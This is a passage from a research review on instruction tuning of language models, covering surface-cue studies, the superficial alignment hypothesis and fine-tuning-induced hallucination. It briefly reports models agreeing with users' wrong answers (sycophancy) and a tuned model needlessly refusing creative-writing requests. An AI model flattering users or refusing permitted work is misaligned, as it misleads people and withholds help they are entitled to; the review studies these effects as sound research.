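In that test, the 3-billion-weight T0 did about as well with misleading questions as with proper ones. T0++, which has 11 billion weights and learned from more datasets, did better with proper questions than with any other kind. But it still scored 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper questions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model judging grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ seems to have responded to the layout of two sentences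 and a yes-or-no question rather than to the question's meaning.

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a version of T5 with 770 million weights on altered task definitions from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. They reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of the permitted answers and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. On new tasks, models tuned this way did almost as well as models tuned with full definitions.

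They also found that a large part of the benefit came from learning the answer format. With one training example per task, the share of answers on the permitted list rose from 27% to 97%. Accuracy on classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%, nearly the same as the 42.6% scored by picking a permitted answer at random. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models eventually learned something beyond the format.

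The experiment with shortened definitions has the same weakness as the one with irrelevant templates. Its prompts still contained two solved examples, and a model could often work out the task from those. A model that was able to use the definition could therefore still do well without it.

Kung and Peng found a larger effect in Alpaca, which had learned from varied requests. The table compares Alpaca with its base model, LLaMA 7B. The researchers tuned LLaMA on either full or shortened definitions and tested it on the same kind. They tested Alpaca on both kinds without further tuning. Every prompt included one solved example. The score for written answers measures how much of their wording matches a reference answer.

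| Model | Type of task | Full definition | Shortened definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, tuned on these tasks | Classification | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA, tuned on these tasks | Written answers | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Classification | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Written answers | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Alpaca lost almost 10 points on written answers, so it was using the definitions, at least when it had no list of answers to choose from. FLAN had also done worse on held-out tasks when its tuning data contained no instructions.

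Kung and Peng also tuned models with examples whose answers were wrong but in the right format. This made almost no difference with 50 or fewer training entries per task. But every model did worse when the test prompts contained wrong examples, so the models were using the content of those examples, even though correct examples had added little during tuning.

Both projects show that a model can score well on held-out tasks without using much of its instruction. But neither tested a tuned model with more than 11 billion weights, and both predate current assistants, so the finding may not hold for later models, which were tuned on far more varied requests.

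### Rewording an instruction and changing its meaning

If a model follows the meaning of an instruction, rewording should make little difference. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this with passage ranking, in which a model judges which passages answer a search query. Choi fine-tuned each model on a single instruction, then tested it with ten other wordings of the same task. The spread of its scores measures its sensitivity to wording:

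$$S = \operatorname{sd}\big(M(I_1), \ldots, M(I_{10})\big)$$

Here $M(I_k)$ is the model's ranking score with wording $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sd is the standard deviation. A model that scored the same with every wording would have a sensitivity of zero. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3, tuned either on a short instruction or on one with a detailed definition of relevance.

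| Model | Before tuning | After tuning on the short instruction | After tuning on the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Tuning made the two smaller models much less sensitive to wording. The largest was already fairly stable, and neither of its two tuned versions differed from the untuned model by a statistically reliable amount. The tuned versions did differ reliably from each other, and a third instruction of intermediate length gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar difference that was not statistically reliable, and Mistral-7B showed no similar difference.

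These models had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the results show the effect of further training on one task. The results also depend on how sensitivity is measured. In a second task, about product searches, Qwen3-8B became more sensitive after tuning when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers.

Low sensitivity alone isn't evidence of understanding, because a model that ignored its instruction would have a sensitivity of zero. Ignoring the instruction is a reasonable strategy for a model trained on only one task. To rule this out, a researcher also has to change the instruction's meaning while keeping most of its words. For example, "Decide whether the passage answers the query" could become "Decide whether the passage fails to answer the query". A model that follows the instruction should then reverse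 its labels.

Changing an instruction's meaning isn't a sufficient test on its own either, because a model might respond differently after any change in wording. The table shows why an experiment needs both tests.

| How the model works | New wording, same meaning | Similar wording, new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the instruction | Passes | Fails |
| It reacts to any change in wording | Fails | May pass by accident |
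| It relies on a keyword | Fails if the keyword is gone | Fails if the keyword is still there |
| It follows the meaning | Passes | Passes |

*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) includes both tests, but its instructions appear as text inside an image, such as one to circle every dot. There were 44 cases of each kind of change. When the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, the model carried out the task in 36 cases. When they replaced a keyword to change the task, the model did something new in 20 cases and the original task in 12. When they changed the roles or the order of things in the instruction, it did the original task in two.

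The model therefore responded to more than certain words, but it sometimes did a familiar task instead of the one requested. Testing it only on paraphrases would have made it look more reliable than it was. The experiment also depended on how well the model could read text in an image, so the failure rates may not apply to typed instructions.

Surface cues can explain T0++'s answers to the grammar question, the gains from learning an answer format and the perfect scores on "some" without the utterance. They explain Arai and Ren's results less easily. A rule based only on the wording of "Don't you feel cold?" would give the same answer in every situation, yet most models scored about three times the 20% expected from guessing. The situation may contain cues of its own, such as the word "timid", but a rule that combined the guest's manner, the open window and the question would come close to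 working out what the guest wants.

### When the usual response is wrong

Requests that call for an unusual response are a harder test, because imitating the most common kind of response doesn't work. Suppose a user attaches two contracts and writes, "Summarise the contract." The assistant could pick one, summarise both or ask which one the user means. If $p$ is the probability of the likeliest interpretation, asking is worthwhile when

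$$(1 - p) \times \text{cost of a wrong guess} > \text{cost of asking}$$

If a wrong guess is five times as bad for the user as a question, the assistant should ask whenever the probability $p$ that its guess is right is below 80%. A model could learn from surface cues to ask about certain kinds of missing information, such as the target language of a translation. But cues in the request alone couldn't explain a model that asked which of two contracts the user meant, then stopped asking when an earlier message mentioned that one had expired.

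A model that answers an ambiguous request without asking for clarification might still represent both interpretations. It may have seen few examples of asking because annotators skipped unclear prompts, as InstructGPT's did. Arai and Ren also point out that a question can be unwelcome when someone is being indirect out of politeness. The guest in the draught, for example, would probably prefer the host just to close the window.

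Other requests rest on a false assumption. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave an explanation. Ruis and colleagues mention a similar question, "which linguist invented the lightbulb". To answer such questions well, a model has to notice the assumption, recognise that it is false and infer that the user would want to know.

Current models are getting better at the first of these steps, identifying what a sentence takes for granted. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was 22.2 percentage points more accurate at this with reasoning switched on, and 9.9 points more accurate on a set of naturally occurring sentences. But a model can identify an assumption and still answer as if it were true.

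A model may correct the question about socks only because the combination of words is odd. A better test would keep the question and change its purpose. If the user is writing a comic story about monks who eat socks, the assistant should invent a reason. A model that corrects the user in both cases has probably learned to react to strange questions, while one that corrects only the sincere question is taking the user's purpose into account.

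An instruction can also conflict with a strong habit. Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT, a small model, to answer "no" when one sentence followed from another and "yes" when it didn't. After 32 examples, its median accuracy was 22.2 points lower than with the usual meanings. The model wasn't told that the answers were reversed, so this result shows how strong the habit was but doesn't test whether the model could follow an instruction to break it.

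*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models respond to what an instruction means. The researchers wrote instructions that gave familiar words new meanings, then measured how this changed the probability of the next word in a sentence. The effect depended on the context. Even a large change wouldn't show that a model had adopted the new meaning, because it might only have learned to write one word in place of another. A stricter test would be to tell the model that "hot" now means cold, then ask whether a bowl of "hot" soup needs reheating.

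## Whether tuning teaches instruction following or brings out what was already learned

A tuned model may take "Don't you feel cold?" as a request because the written pairs taught it to interpret such remarks that way, or it may have learned this during pretraining and tuning only made it respond. Tests of finished assistants can't settle this, since either kind of training could produce the same answers. Researchers instead compare base models with tuned ones, or remove something from the training and see what the model can still do.

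### Two accounts of what tuning changes

On the first account, the base model knows plenty of facts and can write fluently, but it doesn't connect a request with the text that would satisfy it. Tuning on pairs of requests and responses teaches it that connection. Kumar (2026) takes this view in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, which suggests that humans evolved a tendency to follow instructions, whereas in a language model the skill is "externally added by additional training".

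On the second account, often called elicitation, the base model can already match responses to requests. It gives the right response a higher probability than other responses, but gives even more to texts that aren't responses at all, such as a second request. Tuning then only has to make responses in general more probable. In its purest form, for a request $r$ and a text $y$ that might follow it,

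$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid r)\, g(y)}{Z(r)}$$

The factor $g(y)$ is large for texts that look like an assistant's response and small for other texts, and it doesn't depend on the request. $Z(r)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model gives a probability of 0.02 to another request, 0.001 to the recipe and 0.00001 to an explanation of inflation. If $g$ is 1 for another request and 100 for both the recipe and the explanation, the products are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.001. The recipe is now five times as probable as another request. It is also 100 times as probable as the explanation, and that difference comes entirely from the base model, because $g$ is the same for both. If the base model had given the recipe and the explanation the same probability, no choice of $g$ could have made the recipe more probable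 than the explanation, and tuning would have had to teach the difference.

The truth could also lie in between. A base model might connect requests with responses only weakly, and tuning might strengthen the connection.

### A thousand pairs

The best-known version of the second account is the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and later training teaches it which kind of format to use with users. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

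The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 request-response pairs. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose varied requests but kept the responses similar in style.

Crowdworkers judged the tuned model's responses to 300 test prompts at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and Davinci-003's 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a LLaMA 65B tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. When Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange pairs, its helpfulness score stopped improving, but more varied requests and better responses did raise it.

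The training pairs contained no conversations, and when the researchers chatted with the model, it failed to do what the user wanted in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but 30 dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse if it had learned nothing about conversation before.

But learning from a few examples doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Someone who knows many card games can learn a new one in a few minutes without having known it beforehand. Zhou and colleagues also report that as few as six examples could determine whether the model managed to write texts with a complex structure. Those examples may have brought out an existing ability, or the model may have been well prepared to learn a new one quickly.

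### No training at all

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model with its base model token by token. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, which had been through both supervised and preference training, respond to 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had produced. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

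Tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the openings of refusals. The two models usually agreed on tokens that stated facts. They differed most near the start of a response and less as it went on.

These percentages make the base model look more capable than it is, because it was always continuing a response that the tuned model had begun. Almost anything that follows "Thank you for asking! The" will be an answer. Hewitt and colleagues similarly point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding the other 5% could still be very complicated.

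Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether a base model could start a good response itself, with its weights unchanged. They wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, that describes a helpful assistant and gives three example requests with responses. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the model's responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. The table shows the average scores.

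| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a suitable prompt, two of the three base models scored higher than their tuned versions. But much of the score depended on style. When the examples in the prompt had plain answers instead of friendly, well-organised ones, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. If judges reward an assistant's style, their scores will tend to suggest that style is what matters. Lin and colleagues themselves say tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and tasks where a model acts as an agent.

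*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tested URIAL on more base models and found less favourable results. It used MT-Bench, which follows each request with a second one. On the first request, the base models came fairly close to their official tuned versions, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B matched them. On the second, they did much worse than the tuned models, perhaps because the prompt contained no examples of longer conversations. This fits the improvement from 30 dialogues, where models also needed to see a few conversations before they could carry one on reliably.

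### Training on responses without requests

If tuning teaches a model to map requests to responses, the model has to see both during tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning models on LIMA's responses alone. They kept the chat format but left the user's turn empty, so training raised $P(y)$, the probability of the response by itself, instead of $P(y \mid r)$, its probability given the request. Then they gave the models ordinary requests.

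The response-tuned models answered the requests. Against models tuned on the full pairs, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time and OLMo-7B won 43.7%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Their base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. So most of the improvement came without any examples that paired a request with its response. The remaining gap of six or seven points suggests that including the requests helps a little.

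Hewitt and colleagues checked two other ways the models could have picked up information about requests. The markers in the chat format contained the words "user" and "assistant", which might have been a hint, but Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time when "A" and "B" replaced them. Also, 99 of the 1,030 responses began by restating the request, so a model could have learned from these what kind of answer follows what kind of question. After training on a version in which GPT-4 had rewritten those responses to remove the restatement, OLMo-7B won 43.3% of the time.

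To find out whether the base models could already match responses to requests, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of examples from the Alpaca data, $(r, y)$ and $(r', y')$, and checked whether

$$P(y \mid r) > P(y' \mid r)$$

Before tuning, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to some other request 80.4% of the time. After tuning on LIMA, it did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning therefore didn't improve this ability, even though it greatly changed what the models wrote.

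The test is easier than it sounds because a random response is usually about a different subject, so a model can often pick the right response from the words it shares with the request. A text about mascarpone is more likely than a text about inflation to follow any mention of tiramisu, whether or not someone wanted a recipe. A harder test would compare responses that differ only in the task, such as a summary and a translation of the same article. On the other hand, short texts tend to have higher probabilities than long ones, so a model may have failed some comparisons because the wrong response was shorter.

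### Poems, recipes and three rules

Response tuning still shows a model what good responses look like across many subjects. Hewitt and colleagues also removed this variety of subjects by tuning each model on pairs from a single narrow task. In one dataset, every request asked for a poem with a given title, and every response was the poem. The others contained recipes, short Python programs, school arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and chess games listed move by move. The table shows how often each model won against one tuned on LIMA's pairs.

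| Change to the base model | Training examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 0 | 24.4% | not tested |

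A model trained only on poems usually gave a reasonable answer in prose when asked for something else. But the models kept some habits from their training. The one trained on recipes put a hyphen at the start of an explanation of how American states got their names, as if it were listing ingredients, and the one trained on arithmetic often ended unrelated answers with the marks that introduce the final number in a solution. It used the full style of the arithmetic data only when a request resembled an arithmetic problem.

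Chess was the exception, since the model replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games start with the same few moves. The first token is then almost certain whatever the request, and after "1. e4" the rest of a game is the natural continuation.

These single-task datasets do contain requests, so a model could learn from them the general rule that what follows is what the user asked for. Response tuning rules that out but shows the model a wide range of good answers. The last experiment provided neither. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities at every step:

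- The end token becomes steadily more likely as the response gets longer.
- Fifteen tokens become more or less likely throughout. For example, "I", "What" and "should" become much less likely, and tokens that format lists and headings become slightly more likely.
- Every token that has already appeared becomes less likely.

Each rule adds a score to certain tokens. A score of $s$ multiplies a token's probability by $e^s$, and the program then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The left angle bracket, which appears in the chat markers, gets a score of −4, which makes it about 55 times less likely relative to unaffected tokens. After 100 tokens, the end token gets a score of 6, which makes it about 400 times more likely.

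With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time, about as often as after training on arithmetic or poems. Removing any one of the three lowered its win rate, to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the rule about repetition and 16.3% without the fifteen adjustments. The rules come close to the factor $g$ in the pure form of elicitation, because they contain nothing about which response suits which request. They still depend partly on the request, since the published code also penalises words from the user's turn, which keeps the model from repeating it.

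The researchers adjusted the rules by hand, using a separate set of test requests, and many of the resulting answers were mediocre. They published three of the answers and said only one, an explanation of kickball, was really good.

### Why a win rate may hide what tuning teaches

Developers now often add instruction data in mid-training, so these experiments might only bring out the effects of that earlier tuning. Hewitt and colleagues partly checked for this with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data, and got results much like Llama's. OLMo-7B could still have learned from questions and answers on ordinary web pages, but that would fit the elicitation account, in which models learn to follow instructions during pretraining.

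A more serious problem is that a judge comparing two answers looks at their overall quality, so a fluent answer on the right subject can win even if it ignores part of the request. A response-tuned model might write a good summary but exceed a limit of 50 words, or write for adults when the user asked for something a child could read. Winning 43% of comparisons therefore doesn't show that a model follows such details nearly as well as a fully tuned one. Even a small mistake, like the zucchini pulp in the shopping list, can keep a plausible response from being useful.

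In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and tested them on benchmarks with objective scores instead of overall preferences. Performance in mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions kept rising as a power law, so each doubling of the data improved it by a roughly constant factor. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

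This can be consistent with the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found, because they had ChatGPT rate helpfulness on a six-point scale. A model can stop improving in ways that such ratings capture while still getting more arithmetic problems right with each new batch of examples. The continuing gains don't show that tuning taught those skills from nothing, because more examples could also make an existing skill more reliable. They do show that a thousand pairs aren't enough to get the full benefit of tuning on tasks where success is easy to check.

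### How much information tuning adds

Part of this disagreement comes from words like "superficial" and "knowledge", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

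This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program must include whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights. It can store a prompt or examples in compressed form and use the model to unpack them. The hypothesis is then that for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available.

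For some tasks, the programs were tiny. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from less than 30% to 72.2%. One of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Earlier tuning is less likely to explain these gains because the models came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the stage where developers usually add instruction data.

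Obeying precise instructions took more information than solving math problems. IFEval tests this with requests that contain constraints a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 3 megabytes to get their best IFEval score from the final base version of Olmo3-7B, compared with about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Three megabytes is very little compared with the terabytes of pretraining text, but far more than a good prompt contains.

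After the developers' own post-training, which includes instruction tuning, a program of about a kilobyte was enough to get nearly the best score on either test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, post-training also raised the best IFEval score they could reach from 49.6% to 70.5%, so their methods couldn't get the base model to perform as well as the post-trained one.

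The post-training data included training examples for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may exaggerate the effect of post-training. The program lengths are only upper bounds, since nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. The definition also doesn't specify how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a limit, so they report how performance changes with program length. How much tuning adds therefore depends on the task and on how well the model has to do it.

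Solved examples can also reveal knowledge that a base model doesn't show when given only an instruction. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which models had to state how probable each of several outcomes should be. After one solved example, a base model misplaced less than 20% of the probability on all five tasks, and less than about 10% on three of them. Its tuned version misplaced no more than 10% on any of the five. Tuning made the answers more accurate, but the base model already had most of the knowledge.

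### Where tuning changes the network

If tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, it might need to change the network only slightly. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base versions of OLMo-2 and Mistral with versions given supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Its similarity score equals 1 when two networks arrange a set of texts in the same pattern. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo-2, the score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

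Swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned models barely changed MMLU scores, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in one 13B model. But base models can already answer multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show which layers make a model respond to a request.

The layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B on mathematics with adapters in only one fifth of its layers, near the middle, and it solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems. With adapters in every layer, it solved 28%. Training only the first or last fifth of the layers generally worked worse than training them all. The last layers may change a lot simply because they are closest to the output.

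High similarity can also hide important changes. Two lists of activations with the same overall size and a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of that size. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. After Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2,000 natural language inference examples, its layer 22 activations had a similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the features had a similarity of only 0.557.

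The lower figure may overstate the change, because the autoencoder learned its features from the original model and a small shift can switch a feature on or off. Chopra's model had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the result shows the effect of further training on a narrow task. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from similar activations that tuning changed nothing important.

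*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why models agree with users who state a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the attention heads responsible were already active in the base model. Seven of the ten most important early heads and nine of the ten most important late ones were the same before and after post-training. Post-training strengthened the heads that carry the user's opinion and hardly affected those that retrieve the answer. Similarly, the base models' instruction vectors helped with simple tasks about as much as the tuned models' did.

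Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found a larger difference in how base and tuned models process text. They asked 15 models to classify words as living or nonliving, and repeated each word three times with 1 to 15 other words in between. In all seven base models, repetition made the right answer much more probable, regardless of how many words came in between. In most of the eight tuned models, the benefit was smaller and faded as more words came in between. In two of them, repetition made the right answer less probable.

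The base models seem to have relied on looking back at the earlier occurrence. Ren and Wang disabled the ten attention heads most closely linked to the effect and measured the benefit as a change in the log-probability gap between the right and wrong answers. The benefit fell from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the tuned version.

So tuning can change more than an assistant's style. But several of the tuned models had also been through preference training, and Ren and Wang say their experiment can't separate its effects from those of supervised tuning. The difference might also come from a general tendency to avoid repetition. The difference doesn't refute elicitation, since a network can use an old ability less without learning a new one, but it is hard to describe as a change of format.

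### What this means for intent

If base models can already match responses to requests, they may have learned what requests ask for during pretraining rather than from the written pairs. Pretraining text is full of people asking for things and others responding, in forums, letters and novels. When one character says the room is cold and another gets up to close the window, a model can predict the second character's action more easily if it has inferred what the first one wanted. Andreas similarly claims that predicting a document can require inferences about its author. Tuning would then make the model act on what it already infers from a request.

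Response tuning is the strongest evidence for this, because the models learned to answer requests from data that never showed how anyone had interpreted one. But it doesn't show that base models can interpret indirect requests, since most of the test requests are fairly direct. Yu and colleagues reported more relevant evidence: the OLMo-2 base models scored fairly well on indirect answers, although mid-training may have contributed to those scores.

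Written pairs could still teach a base model something about intent even if it can already identify what a request is asking for. The same question can lead to a helpful answer, a joke, an argument or another question, depending on who replies. Zhou and colleagues chose their Reddit examples by hand because the most popular answers were often jokes. A base model that predicts a joke in reply to a sincere question may have identified what the question was asking for but predicted a reply from the wrong kind of person. Pairs written by people trying to be helpful show the model what kind of person's reply to predict and how such people handle details that a request leaves open, such as the length of a summary.

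## What imitating written responses does not teach

A written response shows one way to handle what a request leaves open, but not which other ways would have been just as good, which would have been wrong, or why the annotator chose this one. A model can infer some of this from many pairs of requests and responses, but the training loss provides no direct signal about it.

### What the loss penalises

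Suppose an annotator writes that the Mill Lane footbridge is "closed until April". After the words "closed until", the model gives "April" a probability of 0.5, "spring" 0.3 and "May" 0.2. One training step raises the score of "April" by 0.5 and lowers the scores of "spring" by 0.3 and "May" by 0.2. The score of "spring" falls more, even though "spring" would have been a good choice for a young reader and "May" is false, because the size of each decrease depends only on the probability the model gave the word.

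Training on many pairs partly corrects this. Some annotators will write "spring" in similar places and few will write the wrong month, so on average training favours acceptable wordings over errors. But the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often annotators would write each response, so if annotators miscopy one figure in a hundred, the model that fits them best will do the same.

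Training on the annotator's text also gives the model no practice with its own mistakes. If a tuned model has a 1% chance of making an error at each token, it will complete a 100-token response without one only 37% of the time. Once it has written a mistake such as "closed until May", it has to continue from a text unlike those in its training pairs. Written responses rarely include an error followed by a correction, so the most likely continuation may well be more text that agrees with "May".

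### How a true answer can teach a model to invent facts

Researchers call a fluent but false statement by a language model a hallucination. One suspected cause is training on correct answers that the model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, give the example "Where is Benedict located?" The answer is Hubbard County, but their base model guessed places such as Louisiana and New Mexico. Training on the right answer could work like this:

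1. An annotator knows the answer or looks it up, and writes it without hedging.
2. The model gives "Hubbard" a low probability, so the loss is high.
3. Training makes "Hubbard" more likely after this question. It may also make a confident place name more likely after any question of this kind.
4. When someone asks about another obscure village, the fact about Benedict is no help, but the habit of naming a place remains.

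The annotator followed the sensible rule of stating what they knew. The model learns only from the statement, so if it lacks the fact, the statement is an example of naming a plausible place.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To measure how reliably it could answer each question, they prompted it with ten different sets of solved examples, recording its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers each time. They then tuned it on equally large sets of questions that differed in how reliably it had answered them. The table shows its accuracy on new questions when training stopped at the best point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes. The last two columns cover only facts that the base model had always got right.

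| Base model's answers to the tuning questions | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

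After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known facts wrong. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Across sets that mixed the two, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the tuning set, and the other two numbers are counts of the known and unknown examples the model has learned to answer. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of the unknown examples lowers the score by about four points. Learning them also made the model worse at kinds of question that weren't in the tuning data, so learning where places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company.

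Tuning worked best on facts the model sometimes got right, rather than on facts it knew perfectly. Tuning can therefore change more than style, because it can teach a model to use uncertain knowledge better. The experiment used one model and questions with very short answers. Stopping the tuning early avoided most of the harm.

### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The smallest model's accuracy on well-known facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the tuning data contained only known facts.

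However, Kaplan and colleagues doubt that the cause is a habit of answering without knowledge. They taught the model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they had codes. A habit of guessing should have developed in both cases. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way, so that learning about Bergadena disturbs what it has stored about Milan.

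Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tuned models on facts about invented people and found that learning unknown facts weakened the models' attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training restored much of this attention and reduced the errors. The harm was greatest when everything of one type, such as every university, was new to the model.

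This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on facts the model had known before, whereas a guessing habit would mostly affect questions it could never answer. The model might also have learned to guess only about places whose names are codes.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on questions of that other kind in *Stick to What You Know*. They tuned Qwen3-4B on three versions of OpenAssistant responses, which they made by using another model to remove some of the factual claims. Of the remaining claims that required factual knowledge, the base model could recall all of those in the first version, half in the second and none in the third. All three versions contained the same 302 refusals. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model tuned on the first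 version refused 214 times, compared with 13 times for the second and 4 for the third.

The refusals in the training data were the same, so the difference must come from the other responses. The examples teach the model to refuse when it hasn't learned the relevant facts, but only if the other responses are limited to facts it has learned. Otherwise, the examples include both refusals and answers for facts it hasn't learned, so they no longer show when to refuse. The responses in the third version also contained fewer claims. Becker and colleagues did not control for this, but it seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

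### Teaching a model to hold back

The simplest fix is to change the written response. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to about 36%.

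Becker and colleagues' full method has a similar drawback. It asks the base model about each claim in a response in five different ways and removes the claims the model can't recall. In the biographies, the share of claims that a fact-checking program could support rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell by half. The fine-tuned model also refused 30 of 541 requests on a test of precise instructions, most of them for creative writing, where it had no facts to get wrong. A refusal used as a training example doesn't show the model the reason for refusing.

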